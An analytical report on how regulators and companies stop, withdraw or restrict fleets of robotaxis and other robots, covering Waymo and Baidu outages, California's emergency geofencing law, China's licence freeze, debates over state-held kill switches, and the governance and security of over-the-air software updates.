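In The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, Koopman blamed the trouble during the blackout on an "operational management failure" rather than the driving software. He said the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he thinks regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand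 some proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, defended the company at a city hearing in March 2026, saying it did not cancel trips already under way because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reports that PG&E's forecasts of when power would return had also proved too optimistic. Both points have some merit. Stopping at noon, when the cars were crossing dark traffic lights without difficulty, would have stranded passengers for no clear benefit. But the company could have stopped accepting new rides at five o'clock without cancelling any trips, and by its own account it took another 55 minutes to do so. Koopman's criticism of that delay seems right.

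Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need not send a request at every dark light. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as Frances Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has also added training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

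Marking the region should help far more than the alert. In the example above, if cars need an answer once an hour instead of every ten minutes, only 13 are stationary, with no extra helpers. But marking the region also removes the confirmations, a safety check that Waymo says it introduced out of caution when its service was young. The check added little if agents nearly always told the cars to go, but removing it will cause some crashes if they often told them to wait. Waymo does not say how often agents gave each answer in its public account or its filing.

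The fix also deals with only one cause of overload, and the next may be different. On 4 July 2026, closed roads and crowds trapped Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. KQED counted more than 30 stuck in the show's only parking area. Some waited so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to help clear them, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). A company spokesperson replied that the service had coped with other large events, including World Cup matches. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, cars stopped in junctions again, and the company paused its San Francisco service at about 11 am.

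San Francisco's approach is to plan for overload in general. SFMTA asked the state to make operators write emergency plans in proportion to the size of their fleets. Operators would also have to consult local agencies on the plans and test them in tabletop and on-road exercises. That would give regulators something close to the proof that Koopman wants. An exercise could measure how long it takes to clear 800 cars from the streets when nobody answers the cars' requests. No such figure has been published.

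### The Wuhan outage

Many robotaxis in Wuhan, a city in central China, stopped within a short time, whereas those in San Francisco stopped one by one as their requests piled up. The public still has no confirmed cause for the Wuhan stoppage. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city.

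Some of the cars stopped on elevated expressways. Lu Guanggu, a passenger on the Third Ring Road, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and about half an hour passed before a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic close by, according to Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Another passenger got through on the car's SOS button within seconds and received a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). A third pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then made more than 20 calls before anyone answered, ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. Police recorded no injuries, though other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

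The police suspected a system failure. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish an investigation's findings. Service resumed in early August in three districts away from the busiest streets. In early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong. The outage had meanwhile led Beijing to stop issuing new robotaxi licences, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

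There are two competing explanations for the outage. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (数智研究社, 2026) attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered each car's minimal risk strategy and made it stop where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thinks a communications breakdown is more likely than a fault in the driving software, and the recorded message to passengers also suggests this. *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, a Vietnamese report by Kiến Thức, relays an unnamed source's claim that Baidu engineers, wanting to collect data, ordered about 200 cars to stop.

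The evidence for a broken link is stronger, but a broken link alone doesn't explain why only about a tenth of the fleet seems to have stopped. Many cars may have been parked at that hour, or only some may have lost contact. A deliberate order to a selected group would easily explain the number, but the evidence for it is a second-hand account from a single anonymous source.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the link failed, the cars need a better response to losing it. If engineers sent an order, Baidu needs to limit how many cars one person can stop and require that any such order go to a few cars first. The missing report would also help other operators check their own fleets for the same weakness.

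### Ways to stop a fleet

Operators can choose among several kinds of fleet-wide stop, which demand different things of the network, the staff and the robots.

| Kind of stop | Network | Staff | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | One short message, or none if robots halt when they lose contact | Nobody at first, then enough crews to clear every robot | Working brakes |
| Pull over | One short message | Helpers for the cars that find no space | Working sensors and steering, and a free space nearby |
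| Finish the task | A link that lasts until the final task ends | Remote assistance throughout | All its systems, as in normal service |
| Staged return to base | A two-way link, possibly for hours | Dispatchers to choose the order, remote assistance and a depot that can take the cars | All its systems, and enough charge for the trip |

An immediate halt is the easiest command for robots to carry out but the most disruptive to the city around them. It is the right command when movement is the danger, for instance if an intruder is steering the cars or a bad update has left them unable to detect pedestrians. In those cases, blocking a ring road is better than letting the cars run people over. A halt is usually the wrong response to a failed server or a traffic light outage, because the cars can still drive.

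Pulling over keeps the lanes clear if the cars can find space at the kerb. At six metres per car, 800 cars need almost five kilometres of free kerb, and in a dense city centre they may circle looking for it or park in a bus stop. A parked car can wait for hours, but its battery will eventually run flat, as happened on 4 July.

Letting each robot finish its task is best for passengers but leaves the original problem in place longest. In the queue example, a car with 20 minutes of driving left would send two requests and wait about half an hour for each answer, so its passenger would get home after about 80 minutes. An operator can reduce the damage by taking empty cars off the road immediately and letting cars with passengers drive on to their destination or to a safe place to get out.

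A staged return to base works best after the cars have pulled over, and Waymo says it eventually sent cars back to its depots in waves. Suppose each of the 800 cars needs 20 minutes of driving to get home, and therefore two answers from the helpers. That is 1,600 answers, or 80 minutes' work for 20 helpers. If all the cars set off together, hundreds of them stand at junctions for most of that time. If 200 set off at a time, the helpers can just about keep up, and four waves take about 90 minutes. Staging the return gets the last car home no sooner, but the cars wait at the kerb instead of at junctions, so the ambulance can get through.

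### When the robots lose contact

A company chooses in advance what its robots will do when they lose contact with the control centre. If they are set to halt, a network failure can stop the whole fleet without anyone ordering it. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan cars, saying that such a stop is a deliberate safety strategy. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who think the mechanism may not have allowed for how a large-scale failure would affect traffic. They could both be right, because the designers may have chosen a sound response for one car without considering what would happen if a hundred stopped together.

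A car that loses contact with its operator should have a few minutes to drop off its passenger and reach a place where it blocks nobody, and should then stay there. If cars halted as soon as they lost contact, anyone able to jam the mobile network could paralyse a city's fleet. If they carried on as normal, a fleet-wide stop command could not reach them when the operator may need it most. Zhu also argues for pulling over in this way. A mandatory Chinese standard, which its drafters finished in June 2026 and sent for approval, would require a car's own system to respond reasonably when communication becomes unstable or remote help fails, according to 数智研究社.

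Smith would put the requirement into the definition of a minimal risk condition, and for four years he has pushed for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as one. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, puts a car at level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without a human, and at level 3 if it relies on a human to take over. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, is arguably only at level 3. Under this change, a company's claim to run driverless cars would depend partly on where those cars stop.

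A small delivery robot can usually halt where it stands, though a dozen on one pavement would block the way for a wheelchair user. Care robots in separate flats cannot block one another, but their users could still have to wait for help. If 800 care robots met the same problem while lifting their users, and each needed a minute of a helper's time before it could put its user down, 20 helpers would take 40 minutes to reach the last one. An emergency lowering control like the one on a patient hoist would spare users this wait.

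## Who may order a fleet to stop or withdraw

In the leased care robot example, the regulator had the authority to stop the robots, but the maker had the means. Robotaxis in California are in much the same position. Officials can order a fleet off a street, off a type of road or out of service, but each order goes to the company, whose staff pass it on to the cars. The one exception is when a police officer or firefighter gets into a car and works its override by hand. The table's rows on emergency services, cities and licensing describe California.

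| Who | What they may order | How the order reaches the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A stop, a restriction or a software change for every robot it built | Directly, from its own servers |
| Operator | A suspension, a recall to base or a smaller service area | Directly, through its fleet software |
| Owner | Only that its own robots stop working | Through the controls on the robot, or an app if the maker provides one |
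| Emergency services | That cars leave or avoid an area, or that one car stop or move | By message or phone call to the company, or by hand in the car |
| City government | Nothing binding, apart from what its emergency officials may order | As a request to the company |
| Licensing authority | Limits on fleet size, places, road types, weather and hours, or suspension of the permit | As a written order to the company |
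| National government | In China, a freeze on new licences | As an instruction to the officials who issue licences |

The owner has the weakest position. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* forbids a maker to let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has the latest validated safety updates. The maker must also warn buyers that they can use the self-driving function only while the maker holds a valid permit. If the state suspends the permit, the maker has to switch the function off and tell the owners why, but only the maker can ask for a hearing. This matters little while robotaxi companies run their own cars, but under a similar rule a care company with 500 leased humanoids could lose the use of all of them and have no right to a hearing.

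Cities also have little power. Before a company starts service, it must tell the local authorities which roads its cars will use, at what times and from what date, but it doesn't need their consent.

### Orders from emergency services

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules' emergency provisions carry out section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July (full text on FindLaw).

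Under that law a dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can send a company an "emergency geofencing message". The message identifies a place by its address, junction or coordinates, or in some other customary way, and states how long driverless cars must keep out. Within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official can extend the time if the emergency continues.

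The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars, so a car stuck behind a fire engine could still be there twenty minutes later without putting the company in breach. The DMV's announcement is stricter. It says that cars inside the zone must exit and that a company may lose its permit for violations. But according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department rewrote its definition of an avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. A company would therefore have a good argument that sending the instruction was enough.

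The law sets no maximum size for the area, so a dispatcher could in principle name a whole city. But the emergency must be "sudden, unexpected" and demand immediate action, which hardly describes an annual city fireworks display or a forecast storm. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had to rely on Waymo's agreement when heavy rain and very high tides were due on Monday 23 November. He announced that the company had agreed to pause its service, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*.

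Each company must also run a dedicated phone line for emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know where all the company's cars are, and must be able to immobilise a car, move it as the emergency official directs, or let the official move it. Every car also needs a voice link with the same time limit. During the December blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo had lasted five minutes on average. Companies certify their own compliance, and a company that does not do so cannot renew its permit or expand its service.

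An official who wants to send geofencing messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days (about six weeks) to explain how. A fire department that has not completed this process before an earthquake may be unable to send the messages when it strikes.

Three days after the law took effect, Waymo cars jammed the streets around the Fourth of July fireworks. Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary to ask for tougher rules, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He cited reports that the manual overrides for police and firefighters "did not work as designed". If those reports are right, the only control that bypasses the company's staff failed when those staff were busiest. Lurie wants overrides that work, more openness from companies before and after big events, and proof that the cars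 can cope with a large incident.

Some residents wanted the cars kept away from big events altogether. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor, told the station that this might work in the short term but not permanently, because cleaners and emergency-room staff still have to get to work at night.

The provisions may not last. The law firm Covington notes that requirements such as the voice link may amount to regulating vehicle design, which is the federal government's role, and that some state and federal politicians have promised to undo the rules.

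### The mayor's messages

Lurie had neither the phone line nor the geofencing power during the blackout of 20 December 2025, so he texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive. At 5:46 pm he told her from the city's emergency centre that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit. He sent five messages in three hours, naming blocked streets from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset and asking for an update on the whole fleet. Mawakana replied to the first reports with a thumbs-up.

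Waymo suspended rides at about 6 pm, within 15 minutes of the message about the fire truck. The two also spoke by phone that evening, and at a press conference two days later Lurie said he had asked her to get the cars off the road immediately and that Waymo had complied. The messages alone do not show whether his request caused the suspension, because requests from Waymo's own cars had by then been rising for an hour and could also have prompted it.

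Lurie apparently did not know that the service had stopped. At 8:24 pm Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had reported were clear, and apologised that her staff had not told him. He asked whether the cars were completely off the roads. She replied that they either had pulled over or were heading back to base, and that in heavy traffic pulling over might be best.

So for almost two and a half hours the mayor managed an emergency without knowing that the company had acted on the request and stopped taking passengers. The new law gives dispatchers a number that somebody must answer, but it does not require a company to tell the city when it suspends or resumes service. Texting worked because the mayor knew the right executive, who was looking at her phone. Officials in a small town might not know anyone at the company.

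### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports the patrol's account that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers, and that they had no communication with the company. The phone line had existed for four months, but officers at a moving roadblock had little time to use it.

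On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running cars without a human driver on any freeway in the state. It found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made after similar incidents in May.

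A finding of imminent hazard lets the DMV suspend a company's permit at once. Otherwise, the department must give 30 days' notice, and a company that asks within ten days gets a hearing before the suspension. After an immediate suspension, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the order stands in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director picks, presides.

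The California DMV's order applied only to freeways. Waymo's cars kept working on ordinary streets in the state, where the company has more than 1,000 in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). On the same day, Waymo went further than the state had asked and stopped freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

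The ban stranded no passengers and delayed no ambulances, because the cars stopped choosing freeway routes. This is about the best a regulator can hope for from a restriction. The weakness is in how the ban ends. Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and under the rules the company supplies the data. The corrections after May evidently did not last. The public learned of the order only on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

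### China's licence freeze

In April 2026, in response to the Wuhan outage, three Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from cities with robotaxis. The authorities then stopped issuing licences, according to unnamed people quoted by The Straits Times, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start test projects or move into new cities. Cars that already had licences kept running, except for Baidu's fleet in Wuhan, which had to stop while local authorities investigated. Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, said their services were running normally.

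Chinese authorities completed a review of the industry in late June and gradually resumed issuing licences (The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, 23 July 2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

A freeze like this leaves every car already on the road in service, so it barely affects passengers but cannot remedy a dangerous fault in those cars. It gives every company a reason to care about its rivals' mistakes, but it punishes companies that made none. Regulators can also impose a freeze for reasons other than safety. They had frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

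### Should the state hold a switch of its own?

In all these cases the government gave an order, or made a request, and a company carried it out. A government could instead hold a control that reaches the robots directly. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Some faults injure people so quickly that minutes count.
2. A company may be too slow, too reluctant or too confused to carry out an order.
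3. Officials would know when to press the switch and what would happen if they did.
4. The switch would prevent more harm than it caused through theft, error and misuse.

Defenders of orders reply that the operator knows what each robot is doing and that the law can make the operator act within minutes. They argue that the state gains almost all the speed of having its own switch, without creating another one for somebody to steal or abuse.

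Most of the public argument concerns AI models, not robots. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want AI kill switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their own systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order them to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* on Lieu's website.

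The bill had stalled by September, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, The Indian Express reports in *What is a kill switch* (2026). The British government rejected the idea that month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

A state-held switch saves only the time between the order and the company's response. In the freeway case that was less than a day, because Waymo withdrew its cars on the date of the order. The DMV had spent the previous six days deciding, and a switch would not have shortened that. Where the danger is slow, a short delay can be useful. OpenAI's staff must pause an AI agent that the company's monitoring flags as dangerous unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before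 disaster strikes*. The case for a state-held switch is much stronger when robots are injuring people every minute.

**Obedience.** Waymo's conduct supports both sides, since it kept dispatchers on hold during the blackout but did more than the state required in November. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act raises a more basic worry in a statement that Ted Lieu's office published: no law guarantees that the largest AI developers can shut their systems down at all. A company without a working off-switch could not obey an order to stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a switch may have to be mandatory and that the debate must also cover how anyone would verify it, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). A regulator could test a robot fleet's switch by ordering a drill on a few hundred robots.

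A stop can affect far more than its target. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, a case that Rozenshtein examines in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The company could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). It is unclear whether the department expected this. An operator that receives an order can warn officials of such effects before carrying it out, a warning they would not get if they held the switch themselves.

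**Hacking.** An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory kill switches for AI agents would threaten the security of critical infrastructure, and the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Both discuss switches held by companies. The objection is stronger against a switch held by the state, because a single stolen key could stop every maker's robots at once.

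Some designs replace the stop command with a permission that expires unless renewed. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid authorisation. If robots worked this way, an attacker could stop them without a key by blocking the renewals. Orders can also be forged. California's law allows geofencing messages to be sent by any commonly available means and does not itself require proof of the sender's identity. A hoaxer could clear a few streets of robotaxis, though the company's staff could ring back to check.

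**Abuse.** Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the government ordered Anthropic's models switched off without a published threshold, independent review or any way to contest the decision. Anthropic carried out the order itself, so leaving the switch with the company gives little protection against a bad order. It does give the company a written order that it can publish and challenge in court. A clear legal standard and a quick hearing protect the company better. California offers a hearing, but it is held by the department that gave the order.

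### A test with 200,000 care robots

If 200,000 care robots, one per client, shared a fault that injured 20 people a day, each client's daily risk would be one in 10,000. A sudden halt would remove that risk but leave every client without help until a human carer could be found. The outcome would depend on how many clients came to harm while they waited. To illustrate with invented figures, we can assume that one client in 100 comes to harm for each day without help, and that agencies can find carers for another 20,000 clients by the end of each day.

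| Order | Injured within ten days |
|---|---|
| Leave every robot working | 200 |
| Halt every robot at once | 11,000 |
| Withdraw 20,000 robots a day, as carers arrive | 110 |
| Switch off only the faulty function, as carers arrive | 30 |

The last row assumes that all the injuries happen while robots are lifting people, and that 40,000 clients need lifting. Carers could take over the lifting in two days, and the robots could keep bringing meals and fetching help.

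The sudden halt does a hundred times as much harm as the staged withdrawal because the assumed risk of going without help is a hundred times the risk from the fault. The two would do equal harm only if a client without help ran a risk of one in 10,000 a day, which is implausibly low for people who cannot get out of bed alone.

A switch with only one setting is therefore unsuitable here, however quickly it works. If the company took another two minutes to respond, the delay would lead to about 0.03 more injuries. At 20 injuries a day, the company would have to delay for about 18 months before a sudden halt on the first day would have done less harm. If only one client in a thousand came to harm for each day without help, that period would be seven weeks. A government could build a switch with finer settings, but to use them it would need to know which function was faulty, who needed lifting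 and where the carers were. The company knows which function is faulty and who needs lifting, and the care agencies know where the carers are.

The regulator is still needed, because a company might deny the fault or call 20 injuries a day acceptable. It should be able to order the company to switch off a named function by a set hour, produce a plan for the clients who depend on it and report daily until carers have reached them. That would be the care-home equivalent of the freeway ban. A geofencing order would make no sense, because a robot can't usefully leave the flat of the person it looks after.

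The answer changes if the company loses control of its robots. Suppose an intruder locks the staff out and uses the robots to injure 5,000 people a day. The company could not order a halt, but a separate switch would reduce the first day's injuries from 5,000 to 2,000. A thief, a careless official or a malicious government could also use the switch when nothing was wrong, which would injure 2,000 people. On these figures, the switch is worth having if wrongful halts are less than one and a half times as likely as a takeover, but nobody knows either probability.

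Lawmakers can improve the odds by requiring two bodies to agree, for example the safety regulator and a judge on call, with each holding half of the key. Reaching the judge might take half an hour, and in a takeover that delay would lead to about 60 more injuries. But no thief or official acting alone could halt the fleet. The robots would also have to lower their clients before stopping, using software that the intruder could not change.

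## Changing a fleet's behaviour by software update

Whoever can update a robot's software can usually also stop it, restrict it and control what inspectors see, all without disclosing it. An update can keep the stop button on the operator's screen but remove the code that makes it work, or delay its effect by ten minutes. It can also shift a geofence by one street or leave one kind of event out of the log. A remote update cannot change an emergency stop wired outside the software, a safety controller that accepts new code only through a cable, or a copy of the log that somebody else already holds.

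Some of these changes don't involve new driving software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changed maps to bar all 3,791 affected cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo reported this in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. An equally quick edit could expand the places and conditions in which the cars may drive, so a rule that covers only new versions of the driving software would miss an important way of changing a fleet.

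### From the build server to every robot

An over-the-air update usually goes through seven steps.

1. **Build.** Engineers combine their changes, and a build server turns the code and trained models into one package. Anyone who controls this server can insert code that no reviewer has read.
2. **Test.** The team runs the package in simulation, on recordings of past trips and on a few robots with staff beside them.
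3. **Sign.** A computer reduces the package to a short fingerprint, which changes if any part of the package does, and uses the secret signing key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Each robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.
4. **Release to a few robots.** The maker picks a small group, ideally in varied places.
5. **Watch.** Staff compare the group's faults, stops and near misses with those of robots on the old version.
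6. **Release to all.** The rest of the fleet gets the package in growing batches.
7. **Undo.** Many robots keep the old version in a second block of memory and restart from it if the new one fails. But a robot that accepts any old version will also accept one with a known security hole. Careful makers therefore set robots to refuse lower version numbers, and undo an update by sending the old code under a new number. This doesn't help if the update broke the robot's network connection.

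A fault can still get through these safeguards. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. The cars also had an older feature that kept them from holding up buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive off while the stop arm was still out.

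Waymo found the first known case of the fault, which occurred on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it in batches between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The last cars received it 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after the decision. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions.

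A small trial would probably not have caught the fault. The 12 citations came within 51 days in a fleet of 3,067 cars, or about one for every 13,000 days of driving by a single car. A trial of 100 cars for two weeks gives 1,400 such days, and would have had about a 90% chance of producing no citation. In general, if a fault appears once in N robot-days, the maker needs about 3N robot-days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Here that is 39,000 robot-days, or nearly 13 days of driving by the whole fleet. A company that also counts near misses will notice sooner. But releasing an update to a few robots first mainly catches faults that show up quickly, such as robots that will not restart, so the maker has to keep monitoring after the whole fleet has the update.

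Waymo's fix may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into it because most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but the first known case in 2025 did not lead to a citation either.

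### Closed lanes, from April to November

Before the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the company had restricted freeway driving twice that year and then lifted the limits.

On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more such cases followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June the company's Safety Board decided on a recall.

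Waymo's first filing, on 17 June, described the remedy in one sentence about software improvements and "additional operational protocols" (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). According to the NHTSA record as amended on 2 July, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered one. Installation ran from 16 to 29 June. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, a week before the regulator received the fuller description.

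The repair covered construction zones, but lanes can be closed for other reasons, as at the Highway Patrol's roadblock on Interstate 280. On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, and the defect it describes now covers closed freeway lanes in general. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a final one.

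Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions and then briefly had its view of the officer blocked. It had finished that update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

| Date filed | Fault | Vehicles | State of the remedy on that date |
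|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Every car had had the new software for 23 days |
| 6 May 2026 | Not stopping for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions in force for 16 days, no final remedy |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Installation had begun the day before |
| 19 November 2026 | Not staying stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | Every car had had the new software for 13 days |
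| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving for eight days, no final remedy |

An earlier Waymo recall, in May 2025, covered software older than a November 2024 release (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025)). A recall of this kind publicly records a change that the company has usually begun or finished. It still has some force, as when NHTSA wrote to Waymo demanding an amended report on the flood recall because the company had not supplied a final remedy.

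In the freeway case, the restrictions worked better than the repairs. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, while new incidents occurred within about three months after the June software update. A maker of care robots has less room for such restrictions, because a car can take a slower route but a client who needs lifting out of bed has no similar alternative.

### Which updates need approval

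US federal law does not require a company to get approval before it updates a car's software. Europe, Britain, Japan and other places use type approval, in which an authority examines a model before sale and every car sold must match the approved version. Because an update can make a car differ from that version, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers both the vehicle and the maker's process for managing updates.

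The maker must assess whether each update, including one installed in a workshop, affects the existing approval or requires an extension of it, according to the software company itemis. Amendments that tighten the record-keeping took effect on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, 2026). When a maker updates cars already on the road, it must give a software identification number to each approval it reassesses, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Britain began applying the regulation to new types of complete vehicle on 1 June (Vehicle Certification Agency, *New GB Type Approval Legislation*, 2025).

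The weakness is that the maker decides which updates matter. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its vehicles predict what other road users will do, and a maker could easily have classed a change like that as routine. Splitting responsibility between two authorities can also leave gaps in enforcement. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a maker's update process and another had approved the vehicle, and proposed that the same authority do both. Britain replied that the update process covers a maker's whole organisation, so the change would have large consequences for makers that deal with several authorities (GlobalAutoRegs).

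Regulation 156 applies to vehicles, not humanoids. In the European Union, most humanoids will come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change after sale that the maker did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties. A care company that installed its own lifting software could therefore become the robot's maker in law. The maker's own planned updates fall outside the definition, which leaves a wide gap if the maker plans to update the robot every month. However, the regulation requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload.

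China's rules for cars come closest to controlling software updates before they are released. In a 2022 notice, the industry ministry told carmakers to file their over-the-air updates with it and to get its approval for those affecting automated driving at level 3 or above. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator also forbade carmakers to use updates to conceal defects. A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

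Prior approval works best for changes that an examiner can recognise from a description, such as an update that removes a stop or opens freeways to the fleet. It would probably not have caught the school-bus fault, which Waymo's own tests had missed. If the fix had waited 30 days for an examiner, the fleet would have received about seven more citations at its earlier rate. It makes sense to require approval for updates that weaken a stop, widen the operating domain or change what the log records, and to let ordinary repairs go out with a notice.

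### What a signing key can do

A robot checks an update's signature but not what the update does, so whoever holds the signing key can get the robots to accept any program, including one that ignores the stop command or sends video from a client's bedroom to a stranger.

A thief who steals the maker's signing key still has to deliver a forged update to the robots. He can reach every robot if he also controls the maker's update server. Otherwise, he has to hijack a network connection or plug a cable into each machine. A thief who controls the server but doesn't have the key can withhold fixes but cannot forge an update.

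A stolen signing key is hard to replace because the maker has to tell its robots to stop trusting it, and that instruction is itself an update. If the old key can sign the instruction, the thief can send a different version first, install their own public key and lock the maker out. Careful makers therefore keep a separate root key offline in a safe and use it only to replace signing keys. If a thief gets the root key too, somebody may have to visit every robot.

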